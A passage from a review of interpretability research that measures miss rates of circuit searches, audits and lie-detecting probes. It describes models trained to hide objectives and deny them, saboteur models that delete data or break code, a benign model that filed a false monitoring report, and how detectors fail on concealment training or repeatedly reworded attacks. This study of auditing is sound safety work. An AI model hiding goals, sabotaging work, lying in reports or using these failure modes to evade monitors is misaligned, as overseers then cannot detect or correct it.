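Averaging over 100 independent prompts would reduce a scatter of 50% to an error of about 5% in the mean. That would be accurate enough for many purposes, but a circuit includes or excludes each edge depending on whether its score passes a cut-off. If many edges have scores near the cut-off, small errors add some edges to the circuit and remove others.

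Méloux, Portet and Peyrard suggest that researchers should call a circuit stable only if its average index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap datasets. For 20-edge circuits, an index of 0.8 means that two searches share about 18 edges. In the bootstrap table above, only the apparent one-edge circuit passes. They present 0.8 as a tentative guideline, and like the 1.5 factor of safety, it is based on judgement rather than derived from an error rate.

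### Changing the settings

A researcher must also choose how to approximate the effects, how to combine them across prompts and what to substitute for an edge's normal signal. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard tried seven combinations of these settings on the instruction-tuned Llama and compared each resulting circuit with a median circuit for the task. Overlap fell as low as 0.07 on the name task and 0.09 on the year task.

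The low figure on the name task comes from circuits of nine and six edges that shared one edge. On the year task, circuits of ten and 28 edges shared three. Differences in size explain some of the low overlap, since a ten-edge circuit can't have an index above 0.36 with a 28-edge one even if it lies entirely inside it. In the original Llama-3.2-1B, one combination of settings returned 448 edges for the name task and another returned seven. The larger circuit contained all seven edges, but the index was only 0.016.

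The index also gives every edge equal weight, so a circuit can score badly even when a core of its edges is stable and only the rest change. GPT-2 small shows some sign of this. When the researchers varied many choices at once on the year task, they got 330 circuits that together used only 464 different edges. The most common edge appeared in 92% of the circuits and the fiftieth most common in 49%. A researcher could reasonably publish the first edge with confidence and mark the fiftieth as doubtful, which would tell readers more than a diagram that shows every edge the same way.

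All these figures come from simple tasks, models with around a billion parameters or fewer, and one family of search methods, edge attribution patching. The researchers argue, plausibly, that other methods would have similar problems because they also average noisy effects and then choose edges, but they haven't measured this.

### Several explanations that fit equally well

Using more prompts will reduce the instability that comes from sampling, but it won't help if the evidence fits several explanations equally well, a problem statisticians call non-identifiability.

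Engineers meet the same problem in structures. Suppose three evenly spaced bolts hold up a bar, and a load of 30 kilonewtons (kN) hangs from its centre. The forces on the bolts must add up to 30 kN, and the outer two must be equal for the bar to balance. Both conditions are met if each bolt carries 10 kN, if the outer bolts carry 15 kN each, or if the middle bolt carries all 30 kN. An engineer could weigh the load a thousand times and still not know how the bolts share it. That requires other evidence, such as the stiffness of each bolt and of the bar.

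A neural network may contain two routes that can each produce the right answer alone. A circuit containing either route then reproduces the model's behaviour. Testing both circuits on more prompts measures more precisely how well each works, but gives no reason to prefer one. A researcher who disables one route may see no change, because the other still produces the answer, and wrongly conclude that the disabled route does nothing.

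Whether this makes a finding false depends on the claim. Both circuits can be enough to perform the task, but the claim that a circuit is how the model performs the task can't be true of both, unless the circuit includes both routes.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that most common interpretability questions have this problem. It cites earlier experiments on networks small enough to search exhaustively, in which researchers found several incompatible explanations of the same behaviour, even in random networks. The year task may be an example in a larger model, since the ten-edge and 28-edge circuits shared only three edges but had almost the same circuit error, 20% and 19%.

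Méloux, Portet and Peyrard caution that instability does not prove non-identifiability, because sampling noise can also change a circuit. Repeating the search with more and more prompts could help separate the two. The circuits should converge if noise is the cause. If they instead settled into a few distinct groups, a larger dataset would be unlikely to help.

We have better evidence about the form this ambiguity takes in sparse autoencoders. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activations, changing only the random starting point. They counted a feature as reappearing if another autoencoder had a feature whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. On average, a feature had about a 75% chance of reappearing in another run. Most features reappeared in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost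 none, so few were near the average.

The unstable features mattered much less individually than the stable ones. Removing them did little harm to the rebuilt activations or the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them. But as a group, the unstable features covered much the same region of the activations in every run, though each run divided that region into different features. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with artificial data, where the autoencoders recovered the region containing the true features but not the features themselves.

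A researcher can therefore sometimes avoid the ambiguity by making a weaker claim. The claim that a model stores a certain kind of information somewhere in a region may hold in every run, even if the claim that a specific feature represents a specific concept holds in only one.

### Circuits that are stable and wrong

A search that makes the same error every time will produce a stable result. For example, a probe on a BERT model with random weights would probably find sentiment again in a new set of reviews.

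In the circuit experiments, for example, the circuits for Llama-3.2-1B on the verb task had an average overlap index of 0.80 across newly generated datasets, among the better results for the Llama models. Yet they gave a different answer from the whole model on 77% of prompts, so they usually failed to reproduce the behaviour they were supposed to explain. To anyone who checked only the overlap, this would seem to be one of the more reliable findings.

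In 2024, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues published hypothesis tests for whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the rest of the network can do the task without it, and whether the circuit contains unnecessary edges. They applied the tests to six circuits from earlier research. The circuits built into a network by hand passed, while those discovered in trained models met the criteria to varying degrees.

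These tests take one circuit as given. Researchers can't learn from a pass whether a new dataset would have produced a different circuit, or whether a different circuit would also have passed. In 2025, Nikankin and colleagues used bootstrap samples to choose edges more reliably, and in 2026, Méloux and colleagues extended resampling to the whole search. Some newer methods guarantee that a circuit will stay the same under specified changes.

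Even when a circuit passes all of these checks, the false alarm rate and miss rate of the search that found it are still unmeasured. To measure them, researchers have to run the search on models with planted mechanisms.

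## Planted behaviours and labelled test sets: the miss rates that have been measured

Like crack inspectors, interpretability researchers need known faults to measure a miss rate. They train an unwanted behaviour into a model, then ask someone who doesn't know what it is to find it. They also test probes on conversations already labelled honest or deceptive, and test circuit searches on small networks built around a known circuit.

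### One hidden objective and four teams

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a blind trial on a single model. The researchers invented 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate, and taught Claude 3.5 Haiku that reward models had them. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the biases. It also exploited the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of scoring well with reward models. The researchers also trained it never to admit this aim.

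Four teams investigated the model without knowing how their colleagues had trained it. After an open-ended period, each team received one example of the odd behaviour and had to explain its cause and list other behaviours with the same cause. The three teams with a sample of the training data succeeded, and their breakthrough was finding the few documents in it that described the biases. The fourth team had no access to the training data and failed.

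The best-performing team needed 90 minutes of one researcher's time. That researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, looked through the sparse autoencoder features that activated, and found one that responded to the documents about biases. Anthropic later found that this hadn't required looking inside the model, because searching the training data for text with a similar meaning located the same documents equally well.

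The autoencoder did better in a second test. When the model put chocolate in an omelette, a text search on the recipe found only other recipes, but features for reward model bias were active while the model was writing. The researchers turned these features on and off and showed that the features caused the model to add chocolate.

Three of the four teams succeeded, but this does not establish a miss rate of 25%, because all four examined the same model, like four inspectors examining the same crack. The result is therefore little guide to how often teams would miss other hidden objectives. The teams also knew that something was wrong with the model, and the trial included no normal model, so a team that always suspected a hidden objective would not have been penalised.

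### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger trial with 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, each given one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in almost every conversation. Others need a trigger. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to people who seem to work at Anthropic, and another favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy.

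The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training models on conversations that demonstrated it or on invented documents that described it. They then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods. The milder method gave the model examples of non-revealing answers to imitate, and the stronger one also penalised confessions. Fourteen behaviours, two planting methods and two kinds of secrecy training give 56 models. In the document-trained models that Sheshadri and colleagues first released in March 2026, the stronger method cut confessions from about 51% of test prompts to about 2%.

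An AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model. It could always chat with the model, and in most configurations it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The investigation counted as a success if another AI model judged that at least one guess matched. The researchers ran 16 investigations for each combination of model and tool.

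| What the agent had | Success rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chat and raw text completion, with many generated prompts | 58.0% | 42.0% |
| Chat and sampling of user messages, with many generated prompts | 53.2% | 46.8% |
| Chat and prefilled answers, with many generated prompts | 51.6% | 48.4% |
| Chat only | 35.5% | 64.5% |
| Chat and results from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% | 69.1% |
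| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% | 77.7% |

The first three tools are black-box tools, meaning they use only the model's inputs and outputs. In raw text completion, the model continues a passage outside the usual chat format. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message. In prefilling, the agent chooses the first words of the model's answer. For all three, a second AI model wrote up to a hundred varied prompts at a time. Without that help, the tools did no better than plain chat.

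Steering towards honesty is a white-box tool, meaning it uses the model's internals. It changes the model's activations by adding a pattern associated with honest answers. The other white-box tools were a second kind of steering, sparse autoencoders, activation oracles, and the logit lens, which converts activations from a middle layer directly into predicted words.

Whether white-box tools helped depended on how the researchers had trained the model. With the milder secrecy training, adding a white-box tool raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for document-trained models but made almost no difference for conversation-trained models. With the stronger secrecy training, white-box tools lowered success by 3.5 percentage points for document-trained models and by 3.8 points for conversation-trained models. This last group was the hardest in the trial, and no tool of any kind beat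 plain chat on it by more than 2.1 points.

Averages can hide cases where looking inside a model helped a lot. One document-trained model expresses scepticism about AI regulation, but only when it discusses specific legislation. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features for AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about policy. An activation oracle raised the score to 14 of 16, but two of the black-box tools raised it to 15, so these results don't show that the agent needed a white-box tool.

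The opposite happened with the model that favours Anthropic's staff. No white-box tool helped, but with user sampling the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. When the model wrote messages as a user, it often introduced itself as an Anthropic researcher, which gave the agent the idea of comparing how the model treated people from different companies.

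These miss rates measure the agent and its tool together. One model writes code that fakes success on impossible programming problems, and the autoencoder produced features related to the format of competitive programming problems. The agent saw these features but asked general questions about puzzles and code, and failed to find the behaviour. In two thirds of the runs where plain text completion was available, the agent never used it. A more capable investigator might get more from the same autoencoder. Aerospace trials assess inspectors and their instruments together for the same reason.

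*AuditBench* also cannot give a false alarm rate, because every model in it has a planted behaviour. The agent had ten guesses, with no penalty for wrong ones. An agent that knew the list of 14 behaviours could name the same ten every time without examining any model and succeed on 10 out of 14, or 71%, which is higher than the rate for any tool in the table. The real agent didn't have the list, but the example shows that a success rate is weak evidence when false alarms aren't penalised.

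Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted effort on these false alarms. This is probably one reason honesty steering did so much worse than chat alone.

### An audit that included benign models

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested whether Anthropic's usual audit of a new model would detect that the model was working against the company. They trained three saboteurs from an internal version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which sometimes deleted data or broke code when doing Anthropic's work. The controls were two benign models, the internal version itself and a copy trained on documents about the principles Claude is meant to follow.

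This was a test of behavioural auditing, not interpretability. An automated agent tested the models in a range of scenarios, producing about 2,100 transcripts. A researcher who didn't know which models were saboteurs then had two hours to review the results. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model. He therefore classified all five correctly, which would happen one time in 32 by tossing a coin for each model.

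Five models are too few to show that the audit's miss rate or false alarm rate is low. An audit that catches only 37% of such saboteurs would still catch three out of three about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05), so we can say with 95% confidence only that the detection rate is above 37%. Similarly, an audit that wrongly flags 78% of benign models would clear two out of two about 5% of the time, so we can say only that the false alarm rate is below 78%. To claim at least 90% detection at the same confidence, the researcher would have had to catch 29 saboteurs out of 29.

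These weak bounds apply only to saboteurs like the ones tested, which did not try to evade the audit. They also apply to the human and the automated agent working together. The agent's summary and average scores identified just one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual transcripts had nearly always flagged the sabotage by the other two, but this evidence got lost among thousands of transcripts with milder problems. The researcher found it by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

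### Lie detectors at a fixed false alarm rate

Researchers have measured error rates more often for probes than for other interpretability methods, because with labelled answers they can set a probe's threshold to flag 1% of honest answers and then count how many lies the probe catches.

That threshold is easy to get wrong. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that a linear probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers with a 1% false alarm rate. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute and found a discrepancy in the released code that set the threshold. Correcting it lowered the share of deceptive answers caught to 73.2%, which raised the miss rate from at most 4% to about 27%.

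Cooney and colleagues then tested this type of probe and two other detectors on new kinds of lies. The second detector, a probe called Did-You-Lie, reads the model's activations as it answers a follow-up question about whether it has just lied. The third checks for a pattern in how strongly the model leans towards yes or no on 50 unrelated questions asked after the suspect answer. The researchers set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of answers to ordinary requests.

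They used two kinds of liar. Prompted liars are normal models given an instruction or some other reason to lie. Trained liars have a planted behaviour and are trained to deny it. One, for example, believes the user is female but says it doesn't know the user's gender.

The table gives two measures for each detector. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers not flagged. The ranking score (AUROC) is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen honest answer. Random guessing gives 0.5 on both measures.

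| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | Ranking score, prompted lies | Ranking score, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe of the 2025 type | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

If the linear probe's false alarm rate had stayed at exactly 1%, its balanced accuracy would correspond to catching about 71% of prompted lies but only 5% of trained ones. Its ranking score fell much less, because the probe still tended to score lies higher than honest answers. But the threshold had been chosen on ordinary requests and was wrong for these models, and an auditor who doesn't already know which answers are lies can't easily correct it.

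Training explains only part of the drop. When the researchers instructed a normal model to hide the same belief about gender, the linear probe and the unrelated questions also did poorly, so this type of lie was already hard for them to detect. The Did-You-Lie probe did well on the instructed model but poorly on the trained one, which suggests that training caused its decline.

A fourth detector, an AI model that reads the suspect model's written reasoning, reached 0.82 on trained lies. That figure is inflated because the researchers kept only the lies in which the written reasoning clearly revealed the hidden belief, and this detector was likely to catch those.

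They did so because the labels in such tests can be wrong. An answer is a lie only if the model believes something else, and a model trained to deny a behaviour may have learned to give the denial without believing it is false. In that case, a probe that doesn't flag the denial hasn't missed a lie. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had used in such tests, and for most of them found limited evidence of the supposed beliefs. One model that was supposed to believe the user was female still assumed the user was male 23% of the time.

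### Better probes and a disputed miss

Four months later, *Telling FIBS* reported much better results on some of the same trained liars. It used about 163,000 labelled transcripts and larger probes that combine activations from several layers and many tokens. The researchers tested the probes on seven of the trained liars from Cooney and colleagues and on one of their own. The ranking score was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two with a belief about gender, and 0.63 for the one that deliberately underperforms at maths.

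A much simpler method did as well as the probe. The researchers asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to an admission and a denial. The median ranking score was 0.913 for this method and 0.908 for the probe, so reading the activations gave no clear advantage on these models.

The model the researchers trained themselves shows how much a miss rate can depend on the setting. It steers customers towards a fictional cloud company called Bird Labs, but only if its instructions identify the user as an enterprise customer. When such a customer asked about this goal, the model denied having it, and the probe caught 94% of the denials with a 2% false alarm rate. When a free user asked, the model gave the same denials, but the probe caught 2% of them, no more than flagging answers at random would have caught.

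The researchers suggest that the model may not believe it has the goal when talking to a free user. If so, the probe was right not to flag the model's answers, because it detects statements the model believes to be false. An auditor looking for a hidden goal would still have missed it by asking as a free user. The 94% and the 2% each apply only to the conditions under which the researchers measured them.

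They give a similar explanation for the maths model. Its ranking score rose from 0.63 to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of its underperformance, which supports the idea that it wasn't aware of the habit before. This is reasonable evidence, but reclassifying misses after seeing the results is risky. NASA's reviewers took the same risk when they left out the two inspectors with the worst scores.

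*AgentDecept* trained its probe on the activations of a separate model, GLM-4.7-Flash, while that model read transcripts from the agents that had made the false reports. It didn't use the agents' own activations, so the detection rate measures how well a probe can spot deception through a second model that reads about it. The rate doesn't show how visible the deception was inside the agent responsible.

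Differences between types of deception also make it hard to quote one miss rate for "deception". *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compares 2,000 probes and attributes 70.6% of the variation in their performance to the wording of the system prompts, more than to the other training data or the choice of layer. Using the best single probe for all types of deception improved the ranking score by 0.032 over the baseline, while using the best probe for each type improved it by 0.108. The second figure is optimistic because the researchers chose those probes after seeing the results, but tests on artificial data suggest that some of the gain is possible if the type of deception is known in advance.

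### Misuse probes and longer inputs

Labels for misuse probes are more reliable because an expert can read a user's request and decide whether it asks for help with a cyberattack, without having to establish what the model believes.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that such probes, developed at Google DeepMind, failed on inputs much longer than those in their training data. Part of the problem is that a simple probe scores every token and takes the mean. Suppose that an attack request contains 50 tokens scoring +4, that harmless tokens score −1, and that a mean above zero triggers an alarm. The probe catches the request among 50 harmless tokens, where the mean is +1.5, but misses it among 950, where the mean is −0.75.

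One of their remedies was to use the highest-scoring tokens instead of an average, so that harmless text can't dilute an attack. But a longer input gives more chances for a harmless token to score highly, so researchers have to check false alarms on long inputs separately, as Kramár and colleagues did. They divided their tests into nine groups, with four kinds of harmless input for measuring false alarms and five kinds of attack for measuring misses. The harmless inputs included legitimate cybersecurity questions that closely resemble attacks.

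They also combined a probe, which decided the clear cases, with a language model, which judged the 8% or so in between. The pair made fewer errors than the language model alone, at a small fraction of the cost, although the uncertainty in the comparison was large. Google has since put probes based on this work into Gemini.

None of the techniques tested did much to stop attackers who kept changing their requests until one worked. Cracks don't adapt to inspection, so a miss rate from last year's trial is still useful this year. But a misuse probe's miss rate on a fixed set of attacks is likely to understate how many attacks it will miss once people start trying to evade it.

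### Networks built with known circuits

Researchers can test a circuit search on a network built to contain a known circuit. Tracr, which Lindner and colleagues published in 2023, converts a short program directly into the weights of a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Researchers know which components carry out each step of the program, so they can count how many of those components a search finds and how many others it wrongly includes. InterpBench, by Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), is a set of networks trained to follow known circuits, which makes their weights look more like those of ordinary models than Tracr's do.

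Scores on such networks usually measure how well a search ranks edges in the circuit above other edges. A search can score well and still produce a mostly false diagram, because a circuit contains so few of the network's edges. Suppose a circuit in GPT-2 small has 68 of the network's 32,491 edges, and a search finds 90% of them with a false alarm rate of 1%. It would report 61 correct edges and 324 wrong ones. To be useful, a circuit search needs a false alarm rate far below the 1% or 2% customary for probes.

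In 2023, Conmy and colleagues ran their search method, ACDC, on an easy task, a version of the year task in GPT-2 small. It selected 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. This agreement is encouraging, but the earlier finding was not a known answer, so the comparison would not reveal a mistake that both shared.

Constructed networks avoid that problem but are probably too simple. Each does one small task and has few of the overlapping functions and redundant paths that make circuits in trained models hard to identify. They are therefore a necessary but not sufficient test of a search method, as a notch in a flat plate is for an aircraft inspector.

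### Do planted faults resemble natural ones?

Like the etched cracks in Bishop's trial, planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found strong evidence that this is true of many planted behaviours (*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*).

They studied 33 models that they or other researchers had fine-tuned, meaning trained further, on data about one narrow subject, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 random web texts unrelated to that subject. For each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the original's activations from the fine-tuned model's and averaged the differences across the texts.

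When the researchers converted this average into words, between 20% and 80% of the top words were relevant to the training data. If fine-tuning had changed only how the model handles its special subject, the average should have contained nothing recognisable. When they added the difference to the model's activations as it answered ordinary questions, the model wrote text similar to its training data. For example, a model trained to love cats produced something about cats when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

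The researchers gave these results to an AI agent that didn't know what the training had been about. The agent identified the general subject for 82% of the models without asking them any questions, and for 91% when it could ask each model five. An agent with 50 questions but no access to the activation differences identified the subject for 39%.

The traces seem to be a form of overfitting. Because every training example is about the same subject, the model can improve its predictions by giving that subject a higher probability in every context. When Minder and colleagues removed the average difference from the activations, the models got worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two of the three models tested got better at predicting ordinary text.

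Mixing ordinary text into the training data weakened the traces. When half the data was ordinary text, the agent no longer did well, although some models also learned the planted facts less thoroughly. The broad training that turns a raw language model into a chat assistant left almost no readable trace. A harmful tendency that developed during such training would therefore lack the traces that made the planted ones easy to identify. A method that catches 91% of narrowly planted behaviours might catch very few natural ones.

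The tools in *AuditBench* didn't compare a model with its original version, so they made less use of these traces. But Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their models are also narrow fine-tunes and may be easier to audit than models with natural faults. If so, their best tool would miss more than 42% of natural faults.

Natural faults with known answers are rare, but political censorship provides some. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, used Chinese models that often give false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. Their developers trained this behaviour into them, but not for an experiment. The models sometimes answer correctly, so the facts are evidently stored in them.

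Some techniques that had worked on planted behaviours failed on the censored models. Getting a model to write the user's side of the conversation had helped expose the hidden objective in Anthropic's trial and was the second-best approach in *AuditBench*, but a version of it made the censored models' answers less honest than normal. Casademunt and colleagues also tried a sparse autoencoder and found no evidence that it recovered the suppressed facts effectively.

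Detecting the falsehoods was easier. If researchers presented a censored model's own answers to it as someone else's, it could judge them almost as well as an uncensored model could. Linear probes trained on unrelated true and false instructions did nearly as well on one of the two models and somewhat worse on the other. The larger probes in *Telling FIBS* had a ranking score of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest of six censored models, which was better than they did on most of the models trained to lie.

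That last figure comes from an easy version of the test. An AI judge rated each answer from 0 to 100 for deception, and the test used only answers that scored above 90 or below 10. This is like testing an inspector only on very long cracks and perfect metal. Still, the result shows that natural falsehoods are not always harder to detect than planted ones. Models trained to lie have often had extra training in concealment, which many natural faults would lack.

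While checking their first set of models for *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues scanned 11,060 transcripts for problems they hadn't planted. In about 20% of the transcripts, the model had continued past the end of its answer and invented a reply from the user. They traced this fault to an error in the data for the stronger secrecy training, corrected it, retrained the affected models and repeated all the experiments.

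Such accidents make false alarms hard to define, because nobody can be sure that a model has no faults beyond the planted one, whereas an inspector can be fairly sure that a new metal plate has no cracks. One of the benign models in the saboteur audit gave a false and misleading report when assigned to monitor another AI. If the auditor had flagged that model as a saboteur, that would have counted as a false alarm, even though the misconduct was real.

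## Coverage and proved bounds: how much of a model an explanation accounts for

The miss rates measured so far apply to faults that somebody thought of planting. To say anything about the rest of a model, researchers also need to know how much of it they have examined. An aircraft inspector who checks 800 of 1,000 bolt holes can state a coverage of 80%, because the drawings show every hole. Nobody has such a drawing for a language model, and at least four different fractions can pass for coverage:

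| Counted | Out of |
|---|---|
| Prompts with a usable explanation | Prompts the researchers tried |
| Activation that a second network rebuilds | All activation on sample text |
| Neurons or features with an identified meaning | All neurons or features |
| Faults a search could have found | All faults the model could have |

"Coverage" is also used more loosely. In the June issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), it is how often an AI judge preferred a new set of features to another set as a complete description of a turn in a conversation. The judge preferred the new set 77% of the time, but that figure doesn't measure how much of the turn or the model the set describes.

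### Prompts that a method can explain

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues used attribution graphs to study Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They estimated that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they said the share was hard to quantify precisely. Their published examples all came from that quarter, and they warned that even in those they had captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. If a graph explained, say, a tenth of the computation on each successful prompt, the method would account for only about 2.5% of the computation across all the prompts.

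A failed search for a feature can also be hard to interpret. In about half of the rhyming poems Haiku wrote, the researchers found features for the rhyme word active before the model had started the line, which suggests that it plans ahead. In the other half, either the model hadn't planned or the tool had no feature for the planned word, and the researchers couldn't tell which from the graph.

Newer methods avoid some of the limits of attribution graphs. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) built circuits from a model's neurons, the individual units inside its layers, and found that about 100 of them were enough to control whether the model made its verbs agree with their subjects. The natural language autoencoder can describe any activation, so in a sense it covers every prompt. But as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out, its training does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions, so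 having a description for every prompt does not mean that every description is correct. Neither method has a figure comparable to the quarter.

One reason may be that the largest teams have changed their aims. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering towards solving specific problems. A year later, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic, from fully understanding a model's mechanisms to research that could help safety work immediately or within 18 months. A team that wants to catch particular kinds of misbehaviour has less reason to measure what share of all prompts it can explain.

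### What the replacement network leaves out

An attribution graph describes a replacement network that researchers have trained to imitate part of the model. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced the model's neurons with features that are easier to interpret, much as a sparse autoencoder does. Their largest replacement for Haiku had 30 million features and an average reconstruction error of 21.7%. Their replacement for a smaller, 18-layer model had 10 million features and an error of about 11.5%.

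Despite an error of only 11.5%, the replacement chose the same next token as the smaller model on just half of the test prompts when the researchers ran it in place of the model's neurons. They had left out the easiest prompts, where the model was more than 80% sure of the token, so the match on ordinary text would probably be better. Even so, errors clearly build up as they pass through the layers.

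The researchers add "error nodes" so that a graph reproduces the model's answer exactly. These nodes carry whatever the features failed to rebuild, and nobody can interpret them. When influence on the answer was traced back to where it entered one example graph, 61% came from features and input tokens and the rest from error nodes. A more lenient score, which gives partial credit for incomplete explanations, was 80%.

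People can't read a whole graph, so the researchers prune it, which also lowers coverage. In another example, pruning a graph from 236 nodes to 55 lowered its lenient score from 87% to 70%.

The graphs don't explain how attention layers determine which earlier tokens the model draws on, and neither score measures this larger gap. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku in which year World War II ended, with 1945 as option (B) of three. The graph traced the model's answer to a feature for text following "(b)". It didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that happened through attention. The researchers found many cases in which this omission made their graphs "essentially useless".

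A reconstruction score is also an average, so a rare behaviour hardly affects it. Suppose a model misbehaves only in response to a trigger that appears in one conversation in 100,000. A replacement network that perfectly reconstructed the activations in all the other conversations would score about 99.999% and miss the fault entirely.

A good reconstruction doesn't even guarantee that the features are the right ones, as Korznikov and colleagues found with artificial data.

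### Neurons with one main job

Researchers began training replacement networks because neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. The most famous example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In October 2026, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons are understandable. He treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, calling each a "pole". He estimates that in the open language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. About 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

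These figures come from what he calls preliminary audits of the contexts in which neurons are active. They depend on how weak an activation has to be before the auditor ignores it, since a neuron that is strongly active on text about the Titanic is also weakly active on text about other voyages and steam engines. They also depend on what counts as one job, for example whether closely related idioms in two languages count as one or two.

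The tools matter as well. One tool attributed unrelated functions to the Titanic neuron because it used only the preceding text, while the neuron was often detecting that the next word was "boat". In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The models and methods were different, but a rise from 1.7% to 90% suggests that such a figure depends on the auditor's tools and criteria as much as on the network. Cammarata describes the 90% figure as a broad indication and notes that the sets he examined most closely were relatively small.

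*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study, tested a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in ways that are easier to score. This model divides many of its neurons into groups called experts and sends each token to only a few of them. Silencing the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those experts raised the model's prediction error by 2.9%. AI agents also wrote a description of each neuron studied. Given only the description, a judge could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would be active in a passage, when the comparison was random text. Using the descriptions to simulate neurons token by token reversed 73% of the recoverable damage caused by removing those neurons.

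In an audit of ordinary text, a judge that is right 95% of the time could still produce mostly false alarms. If a neuron is strongly active in only one passage in 1,000, it would not be strongly active in about 50 of every 51 passages the judge picks out.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the silencing test on 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest, so following the computation behind one token would mean reading about twenty times as many neurons. The paper also found that Goodfire's test had left one always-active expert untouched. Counting that expert, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, not 8%. Inneratom-ai plans to test the 90% estimate but hasn't yet.

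Another result supports Cammarata. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. In a Llama model, for example, one neuron adds the name "John" both when the answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is the John who wrote one of the Gospels. An automated label for this neuron's activity never mentions John, so a label can correctly describe when a neuron is active but omit what it adds to the output.

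Features have the same problem. The May 2026 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* describes two features that were active when a model was asked for the colour of grass. Both seemed to mean "green". Suppressing one changed the answer to "red". Suppressing the other did not affect that answer, but it changed the one the model gave when asked for the code that web pages use for green.

They then gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of similar-looking features and asked it to guess which one in each group would affect an answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5, it scored 0.446 from the usual descriptions, barely better than guessing, and 0.355 with information about which later features each one influences. Ten groups is a small sample.

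Someone could therefore label every neuron without understanding the network, just as an engineer could name every part of a wing without knowing how the load reaches the fuselage. This may explain why estimates of understanding differ so much. According to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote in response to Cammarata that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% don't necessarily conflict, because Hilton's refers to the workings of a whole model and Cammarata's to the roles of single neurons.

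Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons and therefore 3.3 million poles, so the 2% to 4% that nobody understands is 65,000 to 130,000 poles. If 100 neurons are enough to control verb agreement, the remainder could contain hundreds of circuits that size.

### Faults that nobody has listed

Nobody can say what share of possible faults a search could have found, because nobody has a list of the possible faults. The closest measure is a success rate on planted behaviours, such as the 58% that the best tool achieved in *AuditBench*. The researchers chose the 14 behaviours behind that figure and had no way to sample them at random from everything that could go wrong with a model.

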